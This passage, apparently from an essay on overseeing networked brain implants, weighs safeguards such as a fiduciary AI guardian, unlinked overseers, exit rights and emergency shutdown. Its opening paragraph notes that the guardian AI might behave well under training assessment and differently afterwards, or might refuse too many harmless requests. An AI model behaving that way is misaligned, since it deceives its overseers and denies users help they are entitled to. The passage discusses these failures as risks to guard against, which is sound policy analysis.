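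Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that the guardian could fail in several ways. It might learn to satisfy its assessors during training and behave differently afterwards. Someone posing as the user might fool it, or it might refuse so many harmless requests that the implant becomes useless. Its developers could also weaken it under financial pressure. They therefore want human review boards, legal remedies and changes to how companies are run, and suggest that independent trusts could hold users' brain data. They also draft a law that would forbid companies from using neural data against a consumer's best interests.

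Even with this support, the idea of best interests raises a difficulty, because a loyal guardian might keep the woman home from a party for her own good. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest letting users overrule the AI, which should allow her to go. But then the guardian can't be the final authority on her interests, and it needs a reliable way to tell whether the override is hers.

A duty to the user also does little to protect anyone else. If halting a bus driver would protect her from a small risk, a guardian concerned only with her might approve it without considering her passengers. A guardian's loyalty to its user also doesn't give the provider a right to rule, since one company could still control a million loyal guardians.

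### Overseers who are not linked

If members of a review board depended on the system, the provider could influence their decisions even without altering their brains. A member who would lose the use of her legs if the provider closed would have a strong reason to keep it open. If the system could also adjust motives, nobody could trust a favourable decision. The God Machine's assembly has this defect in an extreme form.

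Requiring unlinked overseers has drawbacks, however. Disabled people have long objected to others making decisions about their lives without them, and a board of healthy outsiders might know little about what the implant makes possible. Linked patients should be able to give evidence, propose rules and challenge the board's decisions in court. But the power to halt the system has to remain with people the system can't affect.

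Having an implant should not by itself exclude someone from oversight. A patient whose device runs inside her body, and which no outside party can change, is as independent of the provider as anyone else, and more independent than an unlinked official who owns shares in the company.

The table applies the safeguards to four failures.

| Safeguard | The provider adjusts her mood without asking | An intruder halts all users at once | A user wants to leave | The provider goes bankrupt |
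|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate treatment from connection | Prevents it if nobody can change the implant remotely | Protects users who are not connected | Lets her keep the treatment | Treatment continues until something needs repair |
| Fresh consent for new functions | Forbids it but can't physically stop it | No help | Little help | No help |
| Limits on pooled control | No help for one user | Reduces the number affected | No help | No help |
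| Logs outside the system | Reveal it if the implant records honestly | Help to find the cause | Show whether control has ended | Preserve records for a new provider |
| Guaranteed exit and support | Lets her stop it once she notices | Helps if she can reach the switch | Main protection | Main protection if the fund is large enough |
| Fiduciary AI | May refuse to do it | May refuse the command | Should not obstruct her | Little help |
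| Unlinked overseers | Can order the provider to stop | Can require stronger defences beforehand | Can enforce her right | Can appoint a successor |

A safeguard that nobody can enforce won't help with every failure. A right to leave gives little protection if a provider can ignore it, and overseers can't enforce a limit without a way to check compliance.

### The case against strict oversight

Oversight can harm the people it is meant to help. If an extra year of review keeps 10,000 people paralysed, they lose a combined 10,000 years of walking. Their loss attracts less attention than an accident would. Officials may face an inquiry for approving a dangerous implant but probably won't for delaying a good one, so they have a personal reason to be too cautious. Wilkins and colleagues mention that even finding a cybersecurity expert can delay a trial.

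There is also an objection of principle. Doctors must respect a competent woman's refusal of life-saving treatment even if they think it foolish. In *Pharmaceutical Freedom* (2017), the philosopher Jessica Flanigan argues that respect for patients' judgment should also let them take drugs that regulators haven't approved. If the woman knows best whether paralysis is bearable, it seems paternalistic to respect her refusal but overrule her consent, because overruling her restricts her choices for her own good.

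American law has moved only slightly in this direction. In *Abigail Alliance v. von Eschenbach* (2007), a federal appeals court held that terminally ill patients had no constitutional right to drugs still undergoing trials. In 2018, Congress passed the Right to Try Act, which lets some people with life-threatening illnesses seek such drugs without the FDA's permission. The act doesn't cover devices.

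The paternalism objection is strong against rules that stop an informed adult from accepting a surgical risk. It is weaker against most of the safeguards above, which restrict what the provider may do to her. She can accept an operation with a 5 per cent chance of serious injury and still have the right to a log of every time the system moves her. Protecting bus passengers isn't paternalism, because she can't accept a danger on their behalf.

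But limits on a provider can still take away a patient's chance of treatment. Perhaps the implant is free only because the provider profits from the link, and it would withdraw the offer if a regulator banned permanent control. The patient could then fairly complain that a rule meant to protect her had driven away the only company willing to help. The best answer is to fund the implant another way, but a public programme may arrive too late for some patients.

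Letting people waive the safeguards would suit some patients, such as someone who was offered the implant without the link but prefers to have the link, perhaps because she wants emergency control in case she falls. But if everyone can waive outside logs and the right to disconnect, a provider can make the waiver a condition of treatment, and people who wanted the protection lose it. Employment law often forbids workers to waive the minimum wage for the same reason.

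Oversight can also become stricter as a system grows. A fault in the shared software of thirty implants may hurt thirty people and those near them, so concerns about pooled control give little reason to delay a first trial. Once a million people are connected, the same fault could stop traffic across a country. A regulator could set thresholds at which a provider must divide its control, prove that its logs work and test its emergency plan before connecting anyone else. Early trial patients would not have to wait for solutions to problems that arise only in large systems.

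### When shutting down would hurt people

Suppose overseers discover that an intruder could seize emergency control of all million implants. If the system stopped, most users would lose some convenience, others would be paralysed again, and a thousand would be unable to breathe. They all ask the overseers to leave it running.

The overseers should first look for less drastic options than a complete shutdown. They could leave the treatment on but block commands to groups, freeze updates or remove emergency control. Doctors already leave some faulty implants in place. In 2007, Medtronic stopped selling a type of defibrillator lead that was prone to fracture, but it advised against routinely removing working leads from patients because removal was dangerous.

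If the company's management is at fault, someone else could run the system. When the British energy supplier Bulb failed in 2021, a court appointed administrators who kept supplying more than 1.5 million customers until another company took them on. A similar arrangement for implants would need engineers outside the company who understood the software and had lawful access to it.

These measures won't always be possible. The part that helps people breathe might depend on the very connection that the intruder can use. The overseers then have to choose between stopping the system now and running it while they move patients to safer treatment. Counting only deaths, and assuming that misuse is unlikely on any one day, waiting is better when

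q × H × T < S

where q is the daily chance of misuse, H is the number of deaths it would cause, T is the number of days needed to move the patients, and S is the number of extra deaths from stopping at once.

Suppose misuse would kill 5,000 people, the move takes 30 days, and an immediate stop would kill 200. Waiting for the move to finish is better if the daily chance of misuse is below about 1 in 750. If the intruder has already begun to seize people's limbs, the chance is far higher, and the overseers should stop the system unless they can block him some other way.

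The calculation leaves out who would die and why. The 200 patients would die because the overseers switched off a system the patients relied on. The 5,000 would die because of an intruder, and some of them would never have had an implant. Someone who thinks killing is worse than failing to prevent a killing would demand a larger difference before stopping the system. The patients' wish to continue also counts, but only to the extent that they alone bear the risk.

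The dilemma also benefits the provider, because the more people depend on its system, the harder it is for overseers to threaten a shutdown, even if the provider has broken the rules. After the 2008 financial crisis, US law required large banks to submit plans for how they could fail without bringing down the financial system. A linked system needs such a plan before it has many users. Its implants should be able to continue basic treatment without the network, hospitals should know which patients need urgent help, and overseers should rehearse a disconnection with volunteers.

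Stopping enhancement is easier to justify than stopping treatment. A healthy woman who can no longer lift 800 pounds has lost something she valued, and perhaps a job that depended on it, but she can still walk. An overseer with time to plan could stop the enhancement first and continue treatment while doctors found each patient another source of care.
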